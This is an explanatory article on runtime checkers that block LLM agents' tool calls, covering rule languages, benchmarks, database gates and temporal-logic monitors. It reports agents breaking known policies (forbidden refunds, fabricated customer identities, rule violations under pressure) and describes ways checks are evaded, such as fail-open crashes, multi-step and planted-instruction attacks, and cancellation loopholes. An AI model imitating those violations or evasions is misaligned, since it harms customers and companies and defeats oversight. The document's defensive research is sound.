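# Runtime harm checks for language-model agents: rules, planning models and simulators

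## What a runtime harm check does

A runtime harm check tests each action a language-model agent proposes and allows or rejects it before it takes effect. The agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as calling a booking system, running a shell command or moving a robot arm. A software component separate from the agent performs the check. Developers add this component because an agent with write access can delete records or pay out money, often irreversibly, and because stating the rules in the agent's prompt does not reliably keep it from breaking them.

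Checkers differ mainly in how they represent harm. The simplest use explicit rules, such as a ban on refunds to any account that did not pay for the order. Others use a planning model, which formally describes what each action requires and changes. Still others use a learned simulator, which is a model trained or prompted to predict what an action will lead to.

### The agent loop

In each cycle, an agent's language model receives the task, a list of tools and the record of earlier steps, and produces text. If the text contains a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such a system into a language model, a tool runner that holds the tools' data, and a runtime that passes text between the two. A checker usually sits between the runtime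 and the tool runner, where it can inspect the proposed call's function name and arguments before the call changes anything outside the agent.

Suppose an airline's agent proposes a tool call to cancel a reservation. The checker reads the call and, depending on its design, may also read the state and the trace. The state is the facts about the environment that the checker can look up, here in the airline's database, and the trace is the recorded sequence of actions and results so far. If the checker allows the call, the tool runs as usual. If it rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output. The message often gives a reason, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

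Designers also have to decide what happens when this procedure breaks down. The checks written for an airline agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) fail open, meaning that if the checking code crashes, the harness logs the error and runs the call anyway. Crashes therefore don't cause false blocks (rejections of acceptable actions), but they can let harmful calls through. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a language model did the checking, and after three rejections in one turn the system accepted the last proposal by default. This happened in under 1.5% of the episodes with a checker. It is harmless in a simulation but would probably be too risky in a live payment system.

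A checker of this kind can refuse an action but cannot force one. If an agent forgets to issue a refund, the checker has no action to reject. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) trace this limit to earlier theory of security monitors.

Showing an agent the relevant facts may not be enough to make it act correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated procurement projects, in which the user reorders, cancels and repeats steps and the agent must carry out each eligible step exactly once. Without a reasoning phase before each turn, Qwen3-235B got 38% of episodes fully right with only the conversation and 55% with an accurate checklist every turn. A direct instruction about what the current request permitted raised this to 84%, and a gate that also refused forbidden steps raised it to 98%. With reasoning switched on, the instruction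 and the gate no longer differed significantly, so part of the gate's advantage came from the agent's weakness without reasoning.

The design is older than language models. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which he and his colleagues described in 2009, stood between a military robot's controller and its weapons and tested each proposed use of lethal force against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed "shielding" in 2018. They used a formal safety specification and an abstract model of the environment to derive a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, both during learning and afterwards. In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues built small robots that simulated each possible next move and chose by the predicted outcome. A robot might, for instance,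 move to head off another robot, which stood in for a person, before it reached a hole. These systems used rules, formal models and simulation, but in settings with a small set of possible actions and constraints that engineers had already put into formal terms. A language-model agent, by contrast, may have the use of a whole command line and be subject to a policy written in prose.

### Four things that can count as harm

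A checker can forbid an action with a rule such as "Do not change the number of passengers on an existing booking." AgentSpec is one language for writing such rules. Reddy and colleagues define their checks as functions that take the tool's name, its arguments and the current database and return either *allow* or *reject*. Each rule uses one or more predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of a state or an action.

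A rule that forbids a state, rather than an action, sets a condition on the world after the action. For example, "No reservation may have more than five passengers" does not mention any tool. To enforce it, the checker needs some model of how the proposed call would change the database. The benefit is that one condition covers every action that could bring about the bad state, including actions nobody thought of when writing the rule.

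Some harms depend only on the order of actions. Looking up a customer's order is harmless, and so is verifying the customer's identity, but showing the order before verifying the identity leaks private data. Checking a temporal rule therefore requires the trace. Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' checker, expresses this case with a "before" rule that also requires the verified customer to own that order. Rules about order often need facts about the state as well.

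Finally, a checker may estimate how much damage an action will do and reject it when the estimate exceeds a threshold. SafePred, for example, relies on predicted consequences. Of the four methods, only this one can catch a harm nobody wrote down in advance. But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and an inaccurate prediction can lead to a wrong verdict.

The same incident often fits several of these descriptions. A refund to the wrong account is a forbidden action if the rule concerns the refund call, a forbidden state if the rule concerns the ledger, and a loss if someone assigns it a monetary value. The checker needs different information to detect the incident in each case.

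### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Many of the experiments on runtime checks use simulated customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) provides two such environments, an airline with 50 tasks and an online retailer with 115. A language model plays the customer. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. *τ-bench* also introduced pass^k, the chance that all of *k* separate runs of a task succeed. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, this fell below 25% at eight runs.

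The airline domain tests rule-following more than the retail domain does. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, retail success dropped by only 4.4 points, whereas airline success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense helps more with retail tasks than with airline rules about fare classes. The retail tools also enforce many of the rules and return an error when a call breaks one. For airline cancellations, the policy includes the warning that "the API does not check these for the agent", so a forbidden cancellation goes through.

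*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both domains and added 114 telephone support tasks, in which the simulated customer also has tools and may have to switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. The paper reports that the simulated customers had an error rate of 40% in the older retail domain (12% critical errors) and 16% in the new telephone domain (6% critical). Some failures in these benchmarks therefore come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. Later releases corrected mislabelled airline tasks, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

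Both versions score the retail and airline tasks largely by the state of the database at the end of the conversation. If an agent makes a forbidden cancellation, the database ends up wrong and the run counts as a failure, even though no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's observed airline failures were silent in this sense. But if an agent returns an item without first asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy and may still leave the database correct, in which case the run counts as a success.

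### One cancellation request, three checkers

The airline's policy permits cancellation only if the passenger has not flown any part of the trip and at least one of these conditions holds: the booking was made within the past 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the passenger has travel insurance and a covered reason (health or weather). In a hypothetical case, a passenger with an uninsured economy ticket, booked three days ago, tells the agent that they booked it this morning and asks to cancel. The agent relies on this claim and proposes the cancellation.

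An explicit rule expresses the policy as a true-or-false test on the reservation record. The checker looks up the booking time, cabin, insurance and flight status, finds that no permitted case applies, and rejects the call. The passenger's story can't affect the result because the checker doesn't use the conversation. Reddy and colleagues report results on a benchmark task of this type, in which the customer gives a false booking time. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 agents solved it in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The insurance clause would be harder to enforce because the reservation record doesn't show whether a passenger is really ill. The checker would have to either accept the passenger's word or send the case to a person.

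A planning model, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), would list the same conditions as preconditions of the cancel action. It would also list the action's effects, which are that the reservation's status becomes "cancelled" and a refund becomes due. The checker finds the preconditions false and rejects the call. Because the model also lists the effects of other actions, the checker can consider sequences of calls. Under the policy, any passenger can change cabin by paying the difference in fare, and business tickets are always cancellable. Upgrading to business and then cancelling would therefore satisfy every precondition, even though cancelling directly would not. A rule that examines one call at a time would allow both steps without connecting them. The policy doesn't specify whether this is a helpful workaround or a loophole, so the airline would have to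 decide before anyone could encode it.

A learned simulator would instead predict that the call cancels the trip, returns the fare to the passenger's card, and loses the airline money it was entitled to keep. The checker rejects the call if that loss is above the threshold, so it might allow a refund on a cheap ticket. The prediction also depends on the simulator's input. Given only the conversation, the simulator would treat the false booking time as true and predict no loss. But it might detect a problem that the other two checkers weren't designed to look for, such as a second passenger on the same reservation who never asked to cancel.

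All of this assumes that the checker receives the action in explicit form, as a named function with a reservation number. An agent that operates the airline's website by mouse would propose a click at a screen position, and the checker would first have to infer that the click means "cancel". Every rule about cancellations would then be only as reliable as that inference. The checker also needs explicit facts about the people and records involved. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents without any policy in their prompt committed violations in 286 of 300 risky cases. With the organisation's general rules in the prompt, but without the facts about particular people and records needed to apply them, they still did so in 122. An agent cannot reliably obey a rule about restricted files if it has no way to find out which files are restricted, but a checker with access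 to the state can look this up.

### Measuring a checker

Two standard measures of a checker's verdicts are precision, the share of rejected actions that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful proposed actions that the checker rejected. Rejecting a harmless action is a false block, and it lowers precision. Precision is easier to audit because the log contains every rejection. Reddy and colleagues compared their checker's rejections with the reference solutions and found that the cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its rejections and a baggage rule was right in 2 of 42. Measuring recall also requires finding the harmful actions that the checker allowed.

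Accurate verdicts do not guarantee good outcomes, so studies also measure how tasks end. The safe success rate is the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without any safety violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), treats it as the primary measure of whether enforcement works. Suppose an agent without a checker attempts 100 tasks and ends with 50 safe successes, 20 unsafe successes and 30 failures. Its success rate is 70% and its safe success rate is 50%. With a checker added, the agent proposes 40 harmful actions over the same tasks. The checker rejects 36 actions, of which 30 are harmful and six are false blocks, so its precision is 30/36, or 83%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%.

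None of these figures shows what happens to the 20 unsafe successes. If the checker stopped every violation in them but the agent found no permitted way to finish, the safe success rate would stay at 50% and the ordinary success rate would drop from 70% to 50%. False blocks could lower the safe success rate by making the agent fail tasks it would otherwise have completed safely. Some of the 30 failures may also include violations, so the unsafe success rate alone can understate how often violations occur.

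### How often agents break rules without a checker

Kamath and colleagues measured how well agents on τ-bench followed the policies on tool use when nothing enforced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% and GPT-5 scored 83.7%, while open-weight models averaged about 38%. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in Sonnet 4.5's prompt ruled this out, but the agent attempted the refund anyway.

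Studies that re-examine reported successes find worse results. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and judged that 27% to 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation. Their criteria are broad, covering what the agent tells the customer as well as what it does. Sah and colleagues found that without a checker, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, completed 22.7% of airline tasks, none of them safely. The zero is partly due to a strict audit, which counts any customer or order number that the agent did not retrieve from the system as a violation. Still, the practice it penalises is serious. In one retail run, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it.

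The most recent evidence is *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the user stated the rule in the instructions, the models broke it in 4.7% of runs. When the rule was in an internal document that the agent had to consult, they broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% if the system also pressed them to keep going until the task was done. Ordinary work would produce fewer violations, because in these tasks the agent could comply only by stopping short. The rates also varied widely between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke the documented rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

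Very few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had a language model review a sample of violations, and in 89% of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it.

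## Rules that judge one action at a time

Agents sometimes break rules they have been given, so a developer can put a rule into code that runs before each tool call. In the simplest version, the code checks the proposed action, and sometimes the current state, but not earlier actions.

### The AgentSpec language

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small programming language for such rules. Each rule names a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more predicates) and an enforcement (the response). Their main example is a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the agent shouldn't need permission, but the user may one day have a colleague with the same name. The rule is:

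```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, the checker evaluates the predicate. If the recipient isn't a family member, the checker pauses the agent and prompts the user to confirm.

The check describes when to intervene, and the rule takes effect only if every predicate in the check is true. Intervening when either of two conditions holds requires two rules or a new predicate. In AgentSpec, the developer defines each predicate by supplying a function that returns true or false, and much of the difficulty is in writing that function. If `is_to_family_member` only compares the name "Bob" with a list of relatives, a payment to the wrong Bob will go through.

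AgentSpec works inside LangChain, a widely used framework that runs an agent in a loop. It intercepts the loop before an action runs, after an action returns a result, and when the agent declares the task finished. Only a rule that runs before an action can prevent the harm that action would cause, but a rule that runs afterwards can still react to a bad state before the agent continues. Developers can also define their own trigger events, such as a self-driving car detecting a pedestrian.

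AgentSpec rules can respond in four ways. `stop` ends the task, and `user_inspection` leaves the decision to the user. `llm_self_examine` gives the agent's language model the rule it violated and has it plan a different action. `invoke_action` runs an action the rule's author chose in advance, so AgentSpec can replace an action as well as block it. A rule always gives the same verdict for the same input, but what happens next may depend on how attentive the user is or on another answer from the language model.

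### Hand-written rules for code, household and driving agents

Wang and colleagues tested a code-writing agent on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky requests in 25 categories, such as uploading sensitive files or opening a remote connection for an attacker. They wrote one rule per category from descriptions of the risks. The rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of "over 90%" matches the counts if one leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code that didn't contain the requested flaw, which gives 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of the remaining misses were in the category for side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rule flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

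The authors then acted as the user and inspected the flagged programs. They judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run, including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialization (unpacking stored data in a way that can execute hidden code). If the rules had used `stop` instead of `user_inspection`, about one in six blocks would have been false.

The household tests came from SafeAgentBench, which pairs hazardous instructions with safe ones, such as pouring a mug of water onto a laptop and pouring it onto a houseplant. Without rules, the agent completed 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst category, breakage and dropping. With 12 rules, it completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which lets the agent pour only onto objects on an approved list, covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. Such a list prevents the agent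 from pouring onto hazardous objects that nobody anticipated, but also onto harmless ones that the rule's author forgot to include.

Wang and colleagues applied rules from an earlier project, FixDrive, to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. With these rules, the car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios where it had previously broken it. The rules mostly change the settings of Apollo's motion planner. For instance, one rule sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking when another vehicle comes within 10 metres. The result is therefore only weak evidence about agents that choose tool calls.

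Checking these rules takes very little time. Evaluating the predicates took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the household agent, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds. These figures exclude any wait for the user or for a language model to reconsider. The safety results are harder to generalise, because the authors wrote the rules for risks they knew the tests would contain. Rules written by a language model covered the risks less completely.

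### Gates that read the database

The household and code rules rely mainly on the action itself. In airline customer service, whether an action is allowed usually depends on facts in the company's database. Reddy and colleagues (July 2026) wrote checks for τ²-bench's airline domain that look up these facts. Each check, which they call a gate, is a short Python function that doesn't call a language model or change any data.

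Their main experiment used four gates. One rejects cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, one rejects baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags, and one rejects any change to the number of passengers. The last gate rejects a change to any record that the agent hasn't read in the current session, so it is a very simple rule about the order of actions. The software runs the gates in a fixed order, and the agent receives the reason for the first rejection.

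The gates target silent failures, which made up 78% of GPT-4o-mini's observed failures. A gate cannot repair a silent failure caused by an omitted step.

Reddy and colleagues ran each of the 50 tasks five times with and without the gates. They then repeated the GPT-4o-mini experiment with 15 new runs per task and tried GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points |
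|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, replication | 15 | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 |

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly in the tasks where they rejected something. Gates fired in 26 of the 50 tasks. Across the 130 runs of those tasks, GPT-4o-mini's successes rose from 18 to 43, a gain of 19.2 points. In the other 24 tasks, with 120 runs, successes rose from 56 to 62, a gain of 5.0 points. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall figure:

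(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

About four-fifths of the gain comes from tasks in which a gate fired. The 5.0-point gain on the other tasks could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 14.2.

The gates also made the agent more consistent. They raised GPT-4o-mini's chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task from 8.0% to 26.0%. This matters because a deployed agent usually gets only one attempt, and after a silent failure nobody knows to try again.

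The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because Reddy and colleagues didn't replicate it and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, the pattern is similar. Successes doubled from 30 to 60 of 90 runs in the 18 tasks where a gate fired, and fell from 123 to 119 of 160 in the remaining tasks. So GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, though less often than GPT-4o-mini. The study doesn't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 attempt them often enough for the gates to matter.

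Two features of the design limit the conclusions even for GPT-4o-mini. The authors wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, and the replication reran those tasks instead of using new ones. Each rejection also came with a reason, so the agent may have benefited from the explanation as well as the block. The authors didn't test a gate that rejects without giving a reason.

### How often each gate was right

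Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the rejected call. They audited the four gates and a fifth candidate gate for basic economy tickets, which they had left out of the main experiment. The last column shows how overall success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Precision | Wrong rejections | Change when removed, in points |
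|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 100% | 0 of 161 | −2 |
| Passenger count | 100% | 0 of 9 | +4 |
| Basic economy | 83% | 3 of 18 | +6 |
| Read before write | 78% | 20 of 90 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 5% | 40 of 42 | +3 |

The baggage gate is deterministic, but nearly all its rejections were wrong. Across all five gates, 257 of 320 rejections (80%) were correct, and the baggage gate produced nearly two-thirds of the false blocks. These figures may overstate how often the gates were right, because rejecting a change that the policy allows but the reference solution doesn't need would count as correct.

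A precise gate also doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its tasks. The passenger gate was right all nine times, yet success rose by 4 points when it was removed. The cancellation gate is clearly accurate, but the paper attributes almost all the benefit to it on thin evidence. It was the only gate whose removal reduced success, but the reduction was just 2 points, compared with a gain of about 12 from the four gates together, and the paper gives no margins of error for the removals.

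### When a gate can be shown to help

Reddy and colleagues list five conditions that a benchmark must meet to reveal the benefit of such gates:

- The agent's calls have a structured form, so that code can read their arguments.
- The tools are permissive, meaning that they carry out forbidden changes without raising an error.
- Code can decide whether an action breaks the policy from the current state and the call's arguments.
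- The benchmark scores the final state, so that a prevented change affects the result.
- The tasks actually lead agents to break the policy.

Final-state scoring matters only to the experimenter. A company would benefit from a gate that prevented a wrongful refund even if nobody scored the final state. Permissive tools matter to both the experimenter and the company, because a gate adds nothing when the tool already refuses forbidden calls.

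The authors tested this prediction in two settings where they expected no benefit. The first was τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Across eight tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. The authors attribute the drop mostly to a bug that made a gate reject corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. The second setting was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly. A gate that compared calls with the tools' definitions never fired in 200 tasks, and success barely changed (52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it).

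Other data from the same benchmark fit this account. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports how often GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini agents changed the database in tasks where they should have changed nothing. Without gates, this happened in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Part of the difference may come from the mix of tasks, since an agent can make this error only in a task that calls for no change.

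Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that met all five conditions but found none. The closest was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, but only one of the five gates they tried there fired, and it caught an omission rather than a deliberate breach. All the positive evidence therefore comes from one airline. The gain also depends heavily on the tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen for their many violations, the gates raised success by 30.0 points instead of 12.4.

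### False claims from users

A database lookup is most useful when the user lies. In the task where a customer gives a false booking time, the agent can have the 24-hour rule right and still break it, because it treats the booking as new. Reddy and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot help in such cases, because the model is working from false information.

They argue this point without testing it, and they slightly overstate it. The agent can read the same reservation record as the gate, so telling it to check every date against the record might work if it followed the instruction. The gate's advantage is that it looks up the booking time on every cancellation, whatever the customer says.

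A checker that works from the conversation lacks this protection and can fail in other ways. Im also tested gates in which GPT-4.1-mini reviewed each proposed change using the policy's conditions and a shortened transcript. The transcript included at most the last 20 messages and only the first 800 characters of each. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes, and they blocked some valid ones. In one retail run, the order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, so the shortened transcript omitted it and the model rejected a legitimate change to the order.

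The gates in this test were flawed, so the result doesn't prove that model-based gates must fail. In two of Im's three gate settings, the agent's final proposal went ahead even if the reviewing model still objected. Im also didn't correct the shortening and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the failure the shortening caused. But code that reads the order's status directly from the database cannot lose it this way.

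### Changes between the check and the write

A gate can read the correct fact and still allow a harmful action if the fact changes before the action takes effect. This problem didn't arise for Reddy and colleagues' gates, because only the agent changes the airline database during a run. In a real company, other staff and programs change the same records. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 infrastructure operations on PostgreSQL, a standard database system. The operations included restarting a job and promoting a data snapshot to active use.

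Zheng and colleagues timed a second program to alter the data immediately after the check. A check that read the data first and then wrote separately allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. The test was designed as a worst case, and in ordinary use a change would seldom arrive at that moment. Putting the condition inside the database command that makes the change solves the problem, because nothing can then happen between the check and the write. With this method, they recorded no unsafe writes under the conditions they had declared, and it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

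A common alternative is to give each record a version number and reject the action if the number has changed. This also prevented unsafe writes, but it rejected 80% of the actions in trials where the change was harmless. For example, adding an audit note to a snapshot raises its version number without making it unfit for use. Testing the actual condition, such as whether validation has passed, caused no false blocks in these trials.

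The guard also has to take the version number from the system's own log of what it showed the agent. When the guard relied on the number the agent wrote in its proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions by three small models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). Phi-4-mini often wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and occasionally the wrong number matched the record's new version. Testing the condition missed all five further hazards that Zheng and colleagues tried, which their declared conditions didn't mention.

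### A commercial rule checker

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a rule checker as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The checker became generally available in thirteen regions in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for access permissions. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and one matching ban overrides every permission. An example rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets only a user named John process refunds, and only below $500. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that rules can use the call's arguments and the caller's identity but have no access to the tool's database. The $500 limit works because the amount in the call is the amount the tool will pay. AWS's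 *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a weaker rule, which forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order but takes the order date from the call. If a customer convinces the agent of a false date within the 90 days and the agent includes it in the call, the rule won't block the refund.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between decisions, which makes its rules simple enough for automated mathematical analysis. AWS uses this analysis to find rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, and bans that cancel out a permission. The analysis cannot determine whether a consistent rule matches what the company intended, so it might well accept something like the faulty baggage gate. To check this, developers can try a new rule on real traffic without enforcing it. AWS's *Test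 a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a count of the decisions that the rule would have changed. Somebody still has to examine those decisions to find which would have been false blocks.

### When the checker itself fails

A checker can crash, for instance when a record lacks a field that a rule uses. Reddy and colleagues' gates then fail open, letting the action through, whereas a checker that fails closed rejects it. Failing open removes the protection without the agent or the user noticing, and anyone who can trigger the crash, perhaps with malformed input, can switch the check off. Failing closed prevents this, but a single bug can then stop the whole service.

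According to Cedar's documentation, the system skips any rule that causes an error and uses the rest to decide. The designers decided against refusing every request in which a rule failed, because an application that worked well with 100 rules might start refusing everything after someone added a faulty one.

Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. Skipping a permission leaves the action forbidden unless another rule allows it, but skipping a ban may let the action go ahead. Suppose one rule permits refunds below $500 and another bans refunds to accounts under investigation. If the ban causes an error because an account has no investigation field, a refund below $500 goes through. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so an application can refuse the action whenever a ban causes an error.

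A developer can choose whether to fail open or closed for each action. Failing open may be reasonable for a seat change, which an employee can reverse later. For deleting records or paying out money, a temporary stoppage will usually do less harm than a mistake.

### Other tools and multi-step attacks

These rules are specific to the tools they were written for. *AgentSpec* describes a general language, but each rule refers to particular actions and objects, so a rule about sending a Slack message, for example, does not apply to a tool that sends email. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec rules against attacks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. With the tools they were written for, the rules caught essentially every attack in which the agent attempted a forbidden action, but they caught almost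 none with a different set of tools.

The same tests included attacks that spread the harm over several steps, none of which broke a rule by itself. The AgentSpec rules never fired, and the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The paper proposes a competing monitor, so its choice of tests may favour that monitor, but the weakness follows from how the rules work. As *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out, AgentSpec and similar rule languages evaluate the current call without considering earlier calls.

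## Rules that judge sequences of actions

Suppose a coding agent edits a file, runs a security scan, edits the file again and pushes the code to a shared repository. Each action is permitted, but the harm comes from their order, because the scan didn't cover the second edit, which may contain a password or a security hole. A rule that examines only the push can't catch this, since the command would be the same if the agent had run the scan after the second edit.

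Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule for this case in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and applied it to Copilot Chat, a coding agent in the VS Code editor. The rule blocks a push until a code analyser and a scanner for leaked passwords have both checked every recent edit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines such a policy more generally as a function that takes the steps so far and the proposed next step, and returns the probability of a violation. A strict temporal rule is a special case where that probability is always zero or one.

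A checker can enforce some ordering requirements without the trace. Zhang and colleagues also tried their gate on τ²-bench's airline tasks. In one task, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy booking and then changes its flights. The agent requested the flight change first, and the gate refused it because the policy forbids flight changes in basic economy. The gate could decide this from the database alone, since an upgrade changes the cabin on record. But an agent verifies a customer's identity just by looking up a user, which doesn't change the database, so the checker has to keep its own record of the verification.

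### Temporal logic and automata

Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for rules about order, and one version of it covers finite traces, such as an agent's session. A simplified form of the push rule is "after any edit, do not push until a scan has run":

G (edit → (¬push W scan))

G means that the statement in brackets holds at every step of the trace. The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". W stands for "weak until", so ¬push W scan holds if no push happens before the next scan. If no scan comes, it holds only if no push happens in the rest of the trace. The sequence edit, scan, push satisfies the formula, and scan, edit, push breaks it.

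A checker can monitor this formula with a small automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when an event occurs. The automaton starts in the state "clear".

| Current state | After an edit | After a scan | After a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Unscanned | Clear | Clear |
| Unscanned | Unscanned | Clear | Violated |

All other actions leave the state unchanged. Before each call, the checker looks up the state the call would lead to and rejects the call if that state is "violated". The rejected push never runs, so the automaton stays in "unscanned", and the agent can run the scan and push again. The checker doesn't have to reread the trace, since the current state holds everything the rule needs.

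This automaton doesn't record which file the agent edited, so a scan of one file would clear an edit to another. A customer-service rule has the same problem, because verifying one customer shouldn't give access to another's order. Such rules have to compare data from different steps, and a fixed set of states can't cover every possible file or customer.

Other rules require something to happen later, for example that the agent close every file it opens. The agent could still close the file after any given call, so a monitor can find a violation only when the agent tries to finish.

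### How Agent-C tests a proposed call

Agent-C handles both data and obligations of this kind. In one τ-bench task, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. The agent may open the order only after confirming who she is. Kamath and colleagues express the rule like this (with names slightly shortened):

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
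  output(f) != "Error: user not found"
    && state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f)
    && state(exists_order(o)) == true
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the restricted call, and `True` means the restriction applies to every order number. The remaining lines require that the agent has already looked up a user by email and that the lookup returned the ID of the person who owns this order. `output` is the result of an earlier call in the trace, and `state` is the shop's database, which Agent-C reads through functions supplied by the tools' developers.

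Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can express statements about all steps or about at least one step. Without the condition that the order exists, the translation is:

∀t [ tool(t) = get_order_details → ∃s ( s < t ∧ tool(s) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ output(s) ≠ "Error: user not found" ∧ owner(t) = output(s) ) ]

In words, for every step *t* at which the agent opens an order, there is an earlier step *s* at which a successful lookup returned the ID of that order's owner. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C then does the following:

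1. It reads the database facts that the rules for that tool require.
2. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace and writes the whole trace as a formula.
3. It combines this formula with the rules and passes both to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true.
4. It accepts the call only if Z3 finds that such values exist.

The rule requires a lookup before the agent opens Sofia Li's order. If opening the order is the agent's first action, the trace contains no earlier lookup. No later action can change that, so the formulas cannot all be true and Agent-C rejects the call.

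The trace formula does not specify the steps after the proposed call, so Z3 can fill them in with any steps. A call therefore passes if at least one continuation would satisfy the rules. Kamath and colleagues considered requiring every continuation to satisfy them, but this would be too strict, because an agent could nearly always break some rule later. For the rule about closing files, Agent-C allows the agent to open a file. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an event that marks the end of the trace and tests the rule again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error.

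Z3 may not reach an answer within its time limit, which Kamath and colleagues set at two minutes. Agent-C accepts a call only when Z3 finds a solution, so it rejects the call if the check is undecided. In this respect, Agent-C fails closed, unlike Reddy and colleagues' airline gates.

### Generating another call

After a rejection, Agent-C has the language model generate a different call. With open-weight models, which developers can run themselves, the software can access the probability of every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Agent-C has the model write the tool's name and then its arguments, one at a time, in a fixed format. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text in place of a number, Agent-C deletes and regenerates only that argument. If Z3 rejects the completed call, Agent-C deletes everything back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty against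 repeating the same violation. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation for the model to read at its next step.

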